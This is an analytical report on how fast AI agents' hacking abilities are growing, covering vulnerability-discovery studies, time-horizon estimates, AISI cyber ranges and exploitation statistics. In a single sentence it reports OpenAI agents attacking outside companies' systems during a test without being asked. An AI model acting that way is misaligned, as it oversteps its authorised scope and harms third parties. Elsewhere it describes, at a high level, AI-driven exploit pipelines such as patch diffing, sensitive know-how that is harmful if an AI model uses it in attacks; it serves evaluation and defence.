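In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much memorization matters. They collected 132 real flaws disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026, each of which broke a rule specific to its application. For example, Graylog, a program for managing activity logs, let ordinary users create access tokens for their own accounts. It checked that the user was allowed to create a token but not whose account the token was for, so a user could create one for an administrator and act with the administrator's powers. Such a request doesn't crash anything and looks almost exactly like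 a legitimate one.

Yang and colleagues disguised each application by changing its name, web addresses and other identifying details, then checked that the flaw still worked. Each agent had 20 minutes and $5 to find it, once with the source code and once without. Hidden monitors detected whether the agent had broken the rule. The best of six agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11% of its attempts. Together, the six found 63 of the 132 flaws.

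For 20 of the flaws, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the software's real name and version visible. The success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. On Copyparty, a file-sharing program, it rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12.

Memorised answers don't explain the whole difference. With names visible, the agents drew on earlier knowledge in 31.3% of attempts, and specifically on knowledge of vulnerabilities in 24.2%. Knowing how a program normally works can help someone find new flaws in it as well as old ones, and real attackers usually know which software they are attacking. So the disguised test may underestimate what agents can do in practice, while the undisguised one overestimates how well they find unpublished flaws.

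The agent failed most often, in about 35% of the unsuccessful attempts, because it never worked out who should be forbidden to do what. As with Spring's DNS server, the owner's rule isn't always clear from the code. A model that is excellent at finding memory errors may therefore be much worse at finding flaws of this kind.

Yang and colleagues also gave eight agents more time and money on ten flaws that the original six had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts and the older GPT-5.4 in 1 of 20. This is weak evidence of progress, because each model made only 20 attempts and the comparison favours the newer one. The researchers chose flaws that GPT-5.4 had already missed, but GPT-5.6 Sol was trying them for the first time.

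Safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, so its performance couldn't be measured. As developers restrict their public models, outsiders without special access will find it harder to tell whether the newest models have improved.

### What people still do

Discovery can also improve by requiring less human work. Lbath and colleagues rated AI systems on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars, where each level depends on what the person still has to do. At the lowest level the system does nothing, and at the highest it chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods. A system reaches a level only if most of the results it delivers are correct.

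In early 2024, AI models mostly performed single steps in a process that people had designed, such as writing the small programs a fuzzer needs. Later that year, some agents could plan and carry out a whole search, though a person still had to prepare each target or help an agent that got stuck. By mid-2025, agents could find flaws in a given target and prove they were real without that help. By October 2025, they could also write correct patches on their own. Open-weight models reached the same level at finding and proving flaws in April 2026.

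The clearest progress in discovery came before Mythos Preview. A year earlier, an agent could already examine a program on its own and return mostly valid reports of flaws. This supports Epoch's view that earlier models were good at finding flaws, and suggests that the jump in April 2026 was mainly in exploiting them.

Each date in the ratings marks the first documented success, which may be far better than what an ordinary user would get, and many of the reports come from the companies that built the systems. AI agents using Claude models did most of the reading and scoring, even though some of the evidence was about Claude. Two authors then checked every rating and agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy for 90% of the ratings they kept. The review is a preprint and hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

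Even "without human intervention," people normally choose the target and build the system around the model, and the scale doesn't count checking the results afterwards as intervention. In July 2026, OpenAI agents reached the highest level when they attacked outside companies' systems during a test, though nobody had asked them to.

Maintainers still have to deal with the reports. By early November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 findings directly to maintainers of third-party software, who had fixed 165 (5%). Maintainers had fixed 464 (25%) of another 1,871 findings that an outside firm reviewed first. Lbath and colleagues warn that the two groups of reports also differed in other ways, including severity and age, so the review may not explain the whole gap.

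## How fast measured hacking ability has grown

Time-horizon studies test models released over several years on the same tasks with the same budget. They report results in minutes or hours of human work, which is easier to interpret than an abstract score such as Epoch's index. They don't separate finding flaws from exploiting them, because a typical task requires both.

### From test results to a doubling time

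METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering, and others have since applied it to hacking. The researchers first time skilled people on tasks of very different lengths. Many of these tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In one easy challenge, a server encrypts messages with a secret string of bytes that it should have used only once. The player can work out the string by sending the server a message of their own, then use it to decrypt the flag.

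AI models then attempt the same tasks. They usually succeed at the short ones and fail at the long ones, so the researchers fit a curve to each model's results, describing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. They use a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here β is the task's difficulty, for which METR uses the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. θ is the model's ability on the same scale, and the parameter a sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When θ equals β, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2, so θ is the logarithm of the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

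If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a is 1 (with natural logarithms), its odds of success are 60 divided by the length of the task in minutes. The odds are even for an hour-long task, 2 to 1 (67%) for a 30-minute task and 4 to 1 (80%) for a 15-minute task. The model's 80% horizon is therefore only 15 minutes, so it would be a mistake to compare one model's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon. Doubling times are easier to compare because, if a is about the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always about the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both grow at about the same rate.

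Finally, the researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the best horizon rose from 15 minutes to an hour in ten months, it doubled twice, so the doubling time is five months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if it could use 2.5 million tokens on each and the tasks resembled those in AISI's collection. That doesn't mean Sonnet could do most things an expert does in 16 minutes. AISI points out that models fail at some tasks people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. If the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate doubles, that also doesn't mean that the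 model finds twice as many flaws, or that an attacker using it would break into twice as many companies.

### AISI's estimates

AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for these tasks was doubling every eight months at both the 50% and 80% thresholds. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated this figure. By February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The earlier rate amounts to about 2.8-fold growth in a year, and the later one to almost sixfold.

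AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were each well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI couldn't measure how far above the trends Mythos and GPT-5.5 were, because its tasks had become too easy. The longest takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and for the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. A logistic curve can locate the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks. If a model never fails a 12-hour task, the results would look much the same whether its 50% horizon was 24 hours or 24 days.

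The human times are another weakness. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has only a few measured times for the six longest. If experts really needed half as long as AISI assumed on every task, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. But if the times were right for short tasks and double the true times for long ones, the newest models would seem to have gained an extra doubling. Over 14 months, that error could make a true doubling time of seven months look like 4.7 months.

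AISI also recalculated its February figure leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. The real uncertainty is wider, because this range doesn't account for errors in estimates of how long the tasks take humans or for an unusual selection of long tasks.

AISI's older measure is the success rate at each of four levels of difficulty. Apprentice-level tasks require roughly one to three years' experience in cybersecurity. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of these in early 2024 and about half in 2025. Expert-level tasks typically require ten or more years' experience, and no model could complete one before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its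 attempts at them. These success rates rose very quickly too, and they depend much less on exactly how long each task takes a human. But a percentage can't keep doubling, so they're less useful for estimating a rate of growth.

### Peters and Lyptus

Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied the method to hacking in mid-2025 as a self-funded project, some months before AISI's November estimate. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) combined five collections of tasks that would take an expert anywhere from about a second to 25 hours. He found that the horizon doubled about every five months and that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

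Peters called the work a rough research note, and it has several weaknesses. Each model tried each task only once and was limited to 15 or 25 actions, such as running a command, on the capture-the-flag challenges. This may be why o4-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, did slightly better than the company's larger o3. He estimated most of the human times with the help of an AI model. Only one collection had real times, which came from the first team to solve each challenge in an international competition.

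Peters then revived the project with Jack Payne. In an update, Peters said they planned to add flaws from real software, run each model several times and pay a security professional to estimate task times. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus's study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026, had 50% horizons of about three hours.

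| Estimate | Period covered | Threshold | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | since 2019 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | up to late 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026 | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026 | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

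Lyptus's two figures come from the same study, so the starting date alone can change a doubling time a great deal. Starting the fit in 2024 makes sense if the arrival of reasoning models changed the pace of progress, but it leaves fewer models to fit. Results for the newest models also suggest that progress has been faster lately. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were above both of Lyptus's fitted lines, according to a summary of issue 452 of *Import AI*, the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

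Peters's fit begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so his five-month doubling time should be compared with the 9.8 months Lyptus found for that whole period, not with its 5.7. They differ mostly about the oldest models. Lyptus estimated GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds, while Peters's trend line puts it at a few hundredths of a second, far shorter than any task he tested. His figure therefore relies on extending the curve well beyond his data, and Lyptus's is probably the better estimate for the whole period.

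The two studies agree even less on how long a task models can do. Peters's best models were about eight months older than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. At one doubling every five months, the six minutes he measured would have become about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus found about three hours, ten times as long. On Lyptus's recent trend, a tenfold increase takes about 19 months, so the choice of tasks and set-up made more difference than a year and a half of improvement in the models.

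The competition times probably account for some of this gap. Elite teams solve challenges much faster than an ordinary professional would, and Peters also used their times as a reference when estimating other tasks. If a challenge would take most professionals two hours but a team solves it in 20 minutes, a model that solves it gets credit for a 20-minute task. Peters's limit on the number of actions must also have lowered his figure. Neither effect would necessarily change the doubling time much, since both would shorten the horizons of old and new models alike.

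For models since 2024, the evidence supports a doubling time of roughly five or six months better than it supports any particular time horizon. AISI also compares this growth with software engineering, where METR's results imply that the 80% time horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Mythos Preview is included.

These estimates aren't fully independent, though. Lyptus continued Peters's work, and the studies all used METR's method and tested many of the same companies' models. Peters's tasks were also public, and he considered it nearly certain that many of them were in the models' training data. Newer models may have seen more published solutions, so some of their apparent progress could be memorization. He also found models searching the web for solutions until he restricted their access. AISI keeps its tasks private, which makes its results better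 evidence that the growth is real.

### How much effort the model may spend

A model's time horizon also depends on how many tokens it may use. Lyptus normally allowed two million tokens per task. When it allowed ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.76 doublings, which would take about ten months on Lyptus's recent trend.

Part of this gain may be luck. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. A second attempt can succeed by chance even with the same budget. A model with a 50% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in two tries 75% of the time. A cleaner comparison would run every task from the start with each budget.

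AISI has found a similar effect in its own tasks. Models solved about 8% of them only when AISI allowed at least ten million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes a further analysis of 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. In that analysis, each doubling of the time a human needs for a task multiplies the tokens a model needs by about the same factor (a power law). A fixed token limit therefore lowers success rates most on the longest tasks, which determine the best models' horizons.

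AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones. Its limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models from different years comparable, but probably hides some of the growth in what the best models can do with more tokens. Without the limit, though, the newest models would solve nearly every task, and AISI would have no time horizon to report.

Using more tokens helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can when testing an exploit. It is also cheap. At the prices in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker who could get a model to cooperate would have little financial reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

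Open-weight models were also getting closer to the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Lyptus estimated the gap at 5.7 months, the same as its estimate of the recent doubling time, so the best open model would have had about half the horizon of the best closed one.

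### Attacks on simulated networks

The time-horizon tasks test separate skills, while an intruder has to combine many of them. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

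In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. But it couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 successes, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but AISI hadn't seen any model complete Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5.

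Models also do better on the ranges when they use more computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in tokens improved their performance by about the same amount, so going from one million tokens to ten million helped about as much as going from ten million to 100 million. The gains hadn't levelled off at the largest budgets tested.

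AISI designed both ranges with weaknesses for the agent to find, and nobody was defending them. Agents weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI has since built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build and simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate networks for general business, management and research, and automated protection on its machines. AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker, and the agent gets no hints. The agent has to obtain a research network administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to log in.

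Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the Zero Energy cyber range the first time AISI used it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), they succeeded in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports totals of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, and quotes AISI's chief executive as having expected the range to last much longer. AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout 2026, but CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress was still faster than AISI predicted.

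The five hours in the headlines was the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models always succeed, so only speed and cost now distinguish them on this range. The newer model was nearly three times as fast and cost less than half as much.

A jump from never succeeding to succeeding every time may exaggerate the difference between the models. An attack on a network takes a series of steps, and a model that can't do one of them fails every time, however good it is at the others. A slightly better model might get past that step and then finish almost every time. The way the Astra models worked is stronger evidence of a real advance. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their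 own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on any earlier range.

AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent might have improved them. But the test was also easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was also switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. The results are a floor for what the models can do in this network, but the models might do worse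 in one without these gaps.

OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect the same help. The test network was small, with no real staff, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old machines that most companies have. It's hard to know whether a real company's network would be easier or harder to attack, because old machines give an attacker more ways in, while cloud services might require techniques that the test didn't cover.

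The automated protection could block some actions, but there was still no person or AI system watching for intruders or responding to them. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test didn't prove that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices his organisation commonly sees. A company with a good security team would have had a better chance of stopping such an attack, since the median successful one took GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours, and anyone who noticed it during that time could have disconnected the machines it was using.

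## Whether attacks in the world have sped up

AI models' time horizons on hacking tasks have been growing four- or fivefold a year. Attacks could still grow much more slowly, because an attacker needs more than skill. The most direct evidence comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers flaws disclosed and exploited from January 2025 to August 2026.

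### Exploited vulnerabilities

Monthly CVE entries more than doubled between January and August 2026. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers saw attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6, an increase of two-thirds.

Exploitation was still rare, at about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, and it may have grown slightly more slowly than disclosure. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports 48,244 new CVEs in 2025, so 127 exploited flaws would be 0.26% of that year's total, compared with 0.23% in 2026. The difference is too small to mean much, and attackers will probably exploit more of the 2026 flaws later. The rate also depends on how readily people register flaws. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software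 scoperte* mentions about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel in the period Google studied, and Google saw no zero-day attacks on any of them.

Broader catalogues show less growth in exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck listed 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. VulnCheck listed nearly 500 in the first half of 2026. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several such catalogues, shows 852 for 2025 and 674 for the first eight months of 2026.

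| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | 2026 so far | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10.6 | 17.6 | +67% |
| VulnCheck | 74 | about 83 | about +13% |
| Zero Day Clock | 71 | 84 | +19% |

All three record an increase in exploitation, but of different sizes. Google's count is small enough that one busy group of attackers or one large batch of patches can affect it, as its researchers warned in remarks quoted by ITPro. The larger catalogues date each flaw from when it was listed, which may be long after the attacks began. VulnCheck's list is also one of the Clock's sources, so their similar results aren't independent.

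Google's figures for the flaws it rates as high risk are more worrying. Attackers exploited 28 of these in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, which is four times as many per month. High-risk flaws made up about 3% of disclosures in 2026, and attackers exploited roughly one in 24 of them. These figures could be partly circular if Google raises a flaw's rating once attackers start using it.

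### Why most of the growth may be in n-days

Google's average for exploited zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026, so n-days account for a little over half of the growth. But Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, or 7.5 a month, and with that figure zero-days and n-days contribute almost equally to the growth.

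Eleven zero-days a month would be 132 a year, well above the record of 100 in 2023, though Google called the rise marginal. Much of the rise came from August. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 exploited zero-days that month, so the other seven months averaged between nine and ten. August may be the start of a trend or just a coincidence.

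The researchers quoted in TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) explain the growth in n-days by saying that attackers may find it easier to have a language model compare software versions, patches, announcements and sample exploits than to look for new zero-days. A patch shows which lines to read, while a search for a zero-day may have to cover the whole program.

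This is plausible, but the researchers only say it is "possible", and the counts could have grown without it. CVE entries were about 80% more frequent in 2026 than in 2025. If attackers had exploited the same share of them as before, without help from AI, the increase in entries alone would explain at least half of the growth in n-days. It might explain less if many of the extra entries described minor flaws that nobody would want to attack.

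Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the small rise in zero-days. Either AI isn't yet good enough at finding important ones, or attackers are finding many and using them without being detected. He thought the second less likely, since so many researchers are using AI to look for the same flaws. Attackers may also have little reason to look for zero-days while so many machines are still vulnerable to n-days.

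The vulnerabilities that AI finds seem to be more serious on average. Half of those Google identified as likely AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own program on the machine over a network, compared with 26% of other vulnerabilities. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the rest. The high-risk share was 3–4% in both groups, so the difference was mainly a larger share of moderate flaws among those AI found.

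Google attributes much of the difference to people directing AI searches at important infrastructure and at code that controls access to special privileges. The figures therefore can't show that AI is better than people at recognising serious flaws. VulnCheck also didn't find that attackers used AI-found flaws much more often than other flaws.

### How a mean can fall below zero

"Time to exploit" is the interval between a flaw becoming public and attackers first using it. According to *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), Google's Mandiant measures it from the release of the patch. The number is negative if attackers used the flaw before then. Zero Day Clock measures from public disclosure instead.

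Mandiant's mean time from a patch's release to exploitation was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020, 32 for 2021–22, 5 for 2023 and −1 for 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025. AI can't explain most of this fall, because the mean had already dropped to five days by 2023, when AI models could do very little of exploit development.

The Clock's mean fell later and faster than Mandiant's. *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) reports a mean of almost two months for 2024, 21.5 days for 2025 and minus eight hours as of 23 July 2026. The Clock and Mandiant differ by about two months for 2024, so combining their figures into one trend would be misleading.

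The number can also rise and fall within a year. *The exploit gap is closing* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports under 20 hours in April, and *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports just over a day in May.

A single long-running attack can make the mean negative. Suppose attackers start exploiting one flaw 60 days before its patch comes out, and four others 2, 5, 8 and 20 days after their patches. The mean of −60, 2, 5, 8 and 20 is −5 days, even though users had a chance to patch four of the five flaws in time. The median, or middle value, is 5 days.

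If the next year's attacks are identical, except that attackers use the zero-day for 100 days before its patch comes out, the mean falls to −13 days. It falls because the maker took longer to fix one flaw, even though no attacker became quicker. The mean would also fall if investigators found older traces of an attack they already knew about.

Geenens infers from the Clock's negative mean that most of the flaws it tracks are zero-days, but the example shows that this doesn't follow. He also cites the Clock's separate estimate that zero-days make up more than 80% of exploited flaws, which would support his conclusion, but other estimates are much lower. The share is about 62% in Google's 2026 data, and VulnCheck found evidence of attack on or before the day of CVE publication for only 23.43% of its exploited flaws in the first half of the year. Even VulnCheck's figure includes some flaws that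 weren't zero-days, because the software makers had announced them before the CVE entry appeared.

The other problem is that nobody has yet seen the slow attacks on recent flaws. Suppose five flaws become public on 1 January, and attackers first use them after 1, 3, 20, 100 and 300 days. Someone who calculates the mean at the end of January knows about only three attacks and gets 8 days. The mean rises to 31 days by the end of April, when four attacks are known, and to about 85 days by the end of the year, when all five are known.

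If the following year's flaws follow exactly the same pattern, a chart drawn that January will show the mean falling from 85 days to 8. The median is less distorted, but it would still appear to fall from 20 days to 3. Any chart that compares complete past years with an unfinished one will tend to show attacks speeding up.

This probably affected the Clock's figures in May. As described by Tom's Hardware, the Clock's chart of exploited flaws had no 2026 flaw first exploited more than six weeks after disclosure, while about 24% of the previous year's flaws were first exploited that late. A flaw disclosed in March 2026 and first exploited in November couldn't have been on the chart yet. But the bias doesn't explain the whole difference, because a flaw disclosed in January and first exploited in April could have been on the chart.

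A fairer method gives each year's flaws the same amount of time to be attacked. In the example, attackers used three of the five flaws within 30 days in both years, so this method would correctly show no change. By September the Clock was using a 90-day period this way in a chart that compares flaws by severity, but not yet for its best-known number.

Other data suggest that the timing of attacks has changed less than the Clock's mean implies. VulnCheck found that the pattern of delays in 2025 was very similar to that in 2024, although the share of flaws exploited by the day of CVE publication rose from 23.6% to 28.96%. That share fell in 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. These figures confirm that many attacks start quickly, but a single quarter can't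 show whether they start more quickly than before.

### Attacks with a known link to AI

An AI agent called Hacktron discovered CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust software that technicians use to control other people's computers remotely. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed malicious programs.

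This shows that attackers will quickly exploit flaws that defenders find with AI, but not that the attackers used AI themselves. Attackers were exploiting newly announced flaws within days long before 2026. Google called the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

In May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), it was a short program that got around two-factor authentication (the extra code people enter after a password) in a popular tool for managing servers. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but their mistakes in setting it up probably interfered with the plan. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Google found the flaw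 before the campaign began and worked with the maker to fix it. The case is good evidence that criminals were trying to use AI to develop exploits, but not that they had yet harmed many victims by doing so.

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published in November, describes a tool that Google found on a server its operators had left exposed to the internet. According to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026), the tool, exploit_agent, was connected to several language models and continuously compared popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it without human approval. Two months earlier, Google had said it hadn't seen attackers use a fully automated process of this kind.

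The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But Báo Hà Tĩnh's *exploit_agent* points out that Google didn't establish how many victims there were or whether the tool was responsible for all the stolen data. Google's analysts describe the tool as automating "vulnerability discovery", though somebody else had already found and fixed the flaws. The tool is therefore evidence of faster exploit development and fits the study's suggestion about n-days.

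The same report describes attacks on PaperCut, software for managing printers. Attackers were already exploiting two of its flaws as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. In one, the attackers gained control of the whole network's accounts within minutes.

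AI agents being tested also broke into real organisations in 2026, so such agents can break in without the simplifications of a simulated network.

These cases are too few to explain the rise in exploitation, but investigators rarely learn what an attacker used to write an exploit. Google found exploit_agent only because its operators were careless, and there may be many similar tools that nobody has found. But an exploit written by AI may not work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared after the PHP2Shell patches came out in October, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Most were probably written by language models, and defenders had to check or discard them while looking for real attacks.

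### What an attacker needs besides a flaw

Better exploits can increase only the attacks that depend on them, which made up 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. If AI doubled the number of these attacks and left everything else unchanged, total intrusions would rise by 32%. Attackers got in through deceptive phone calls in another 11% of cases, and through an earlier break-in, often by a different group, in 10%. AI may well help attackers with phone calls too, but not by finding software flaws faster.

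Mandiant also recorded a speedup that has little to do with finding flaws. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and hand their access to another group, which might encrypt the victim's files for ransom. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial break-in. A better division of labour can therefore speed up attacks as much as a better tool can. Mandiant concluded that 2025 was not the year when AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still came from human mistakes and neglected systems.

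Attackers also have plenty of old flaws to use. Zero Day Clock's September page shows which flaws people were trying to exploit on honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks. They included a 2017 flaw in a tool for testing PHP programs and a 2018 flaw in Fortinet's security equipment. An attacker who can still get into some machines with an exploit from 2018 may not gain much from a new one. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't determine the number of victims, since the PaperCut campaign reached hundreds of organisations with just two.

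Attackers also need a reason to choose a victim. A working exploit for a small company's website is worth little to a criminal who can't sell the data or collect a ransom, while a spy may spend months on a single ministry. AI can make unprofitable targets worth attacking by reducing the labour each one takes, which Ptacek fears will happen to regional banks and hospitals. So far this is mostly theoretical, because none of these sources includes a count of successful attacks across all organisations.

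Then the victim must not have installed the patch, which large organisations commonly take 30 to 60 days to do.

Some defenders may be getting faster at patching. Among customers of the security-testing company Synack, the mean time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If attackers had meanwhile cut the time they needed to exploit a flaw from 20 days to 4, the average period of exposure would still have fallen, from 43 days to 34. But organisations that pay for continuous testing probably patch more carefully than most. For serious web flaws, xm4ch1ne collected fix times of 48 to 76 days, with no improvement expected through 2026. An average can also hide the unpatched machines that matter most. If a company patches 990 of its 1,000 machines in a day, an attacker can still look for the other ten.

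Even on an unpatched machine, other defences may stop the attack or reveal it in time. Riley reports that the automated tools now in use leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google says attackers are giving up stealth for speed but expects this to change.

Defenders' recent record is mixed. In 2025, victims were the first to notice the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% the year before. But the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14. Routers and similar devices at the edge of a network are especially hard to protect because they often can't run the usual monitoring software.

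### Who gains from faster discovery

Finding a flaw before release is almost entirely good for defenders. The programmer fixes the line, no customer runs the faulty version, and attackers have no public patch to study. According to CERT-EU, finding a flaw this early also costs a fraction of responding to it later, so developers should make AI searches a standard part of building software.

Once software is in use, defenders have more work than attackers. CERT-EU points out that an attacker needs only one working exploit and can ignore the AI's mistakes. A defender has to check every report, then write and test a fix that doesn't break anything else. Each fix permanently removes a flaw from the current version, so CERT-EU still expects software to become more secure in the long run. But announcing each fix also helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it.

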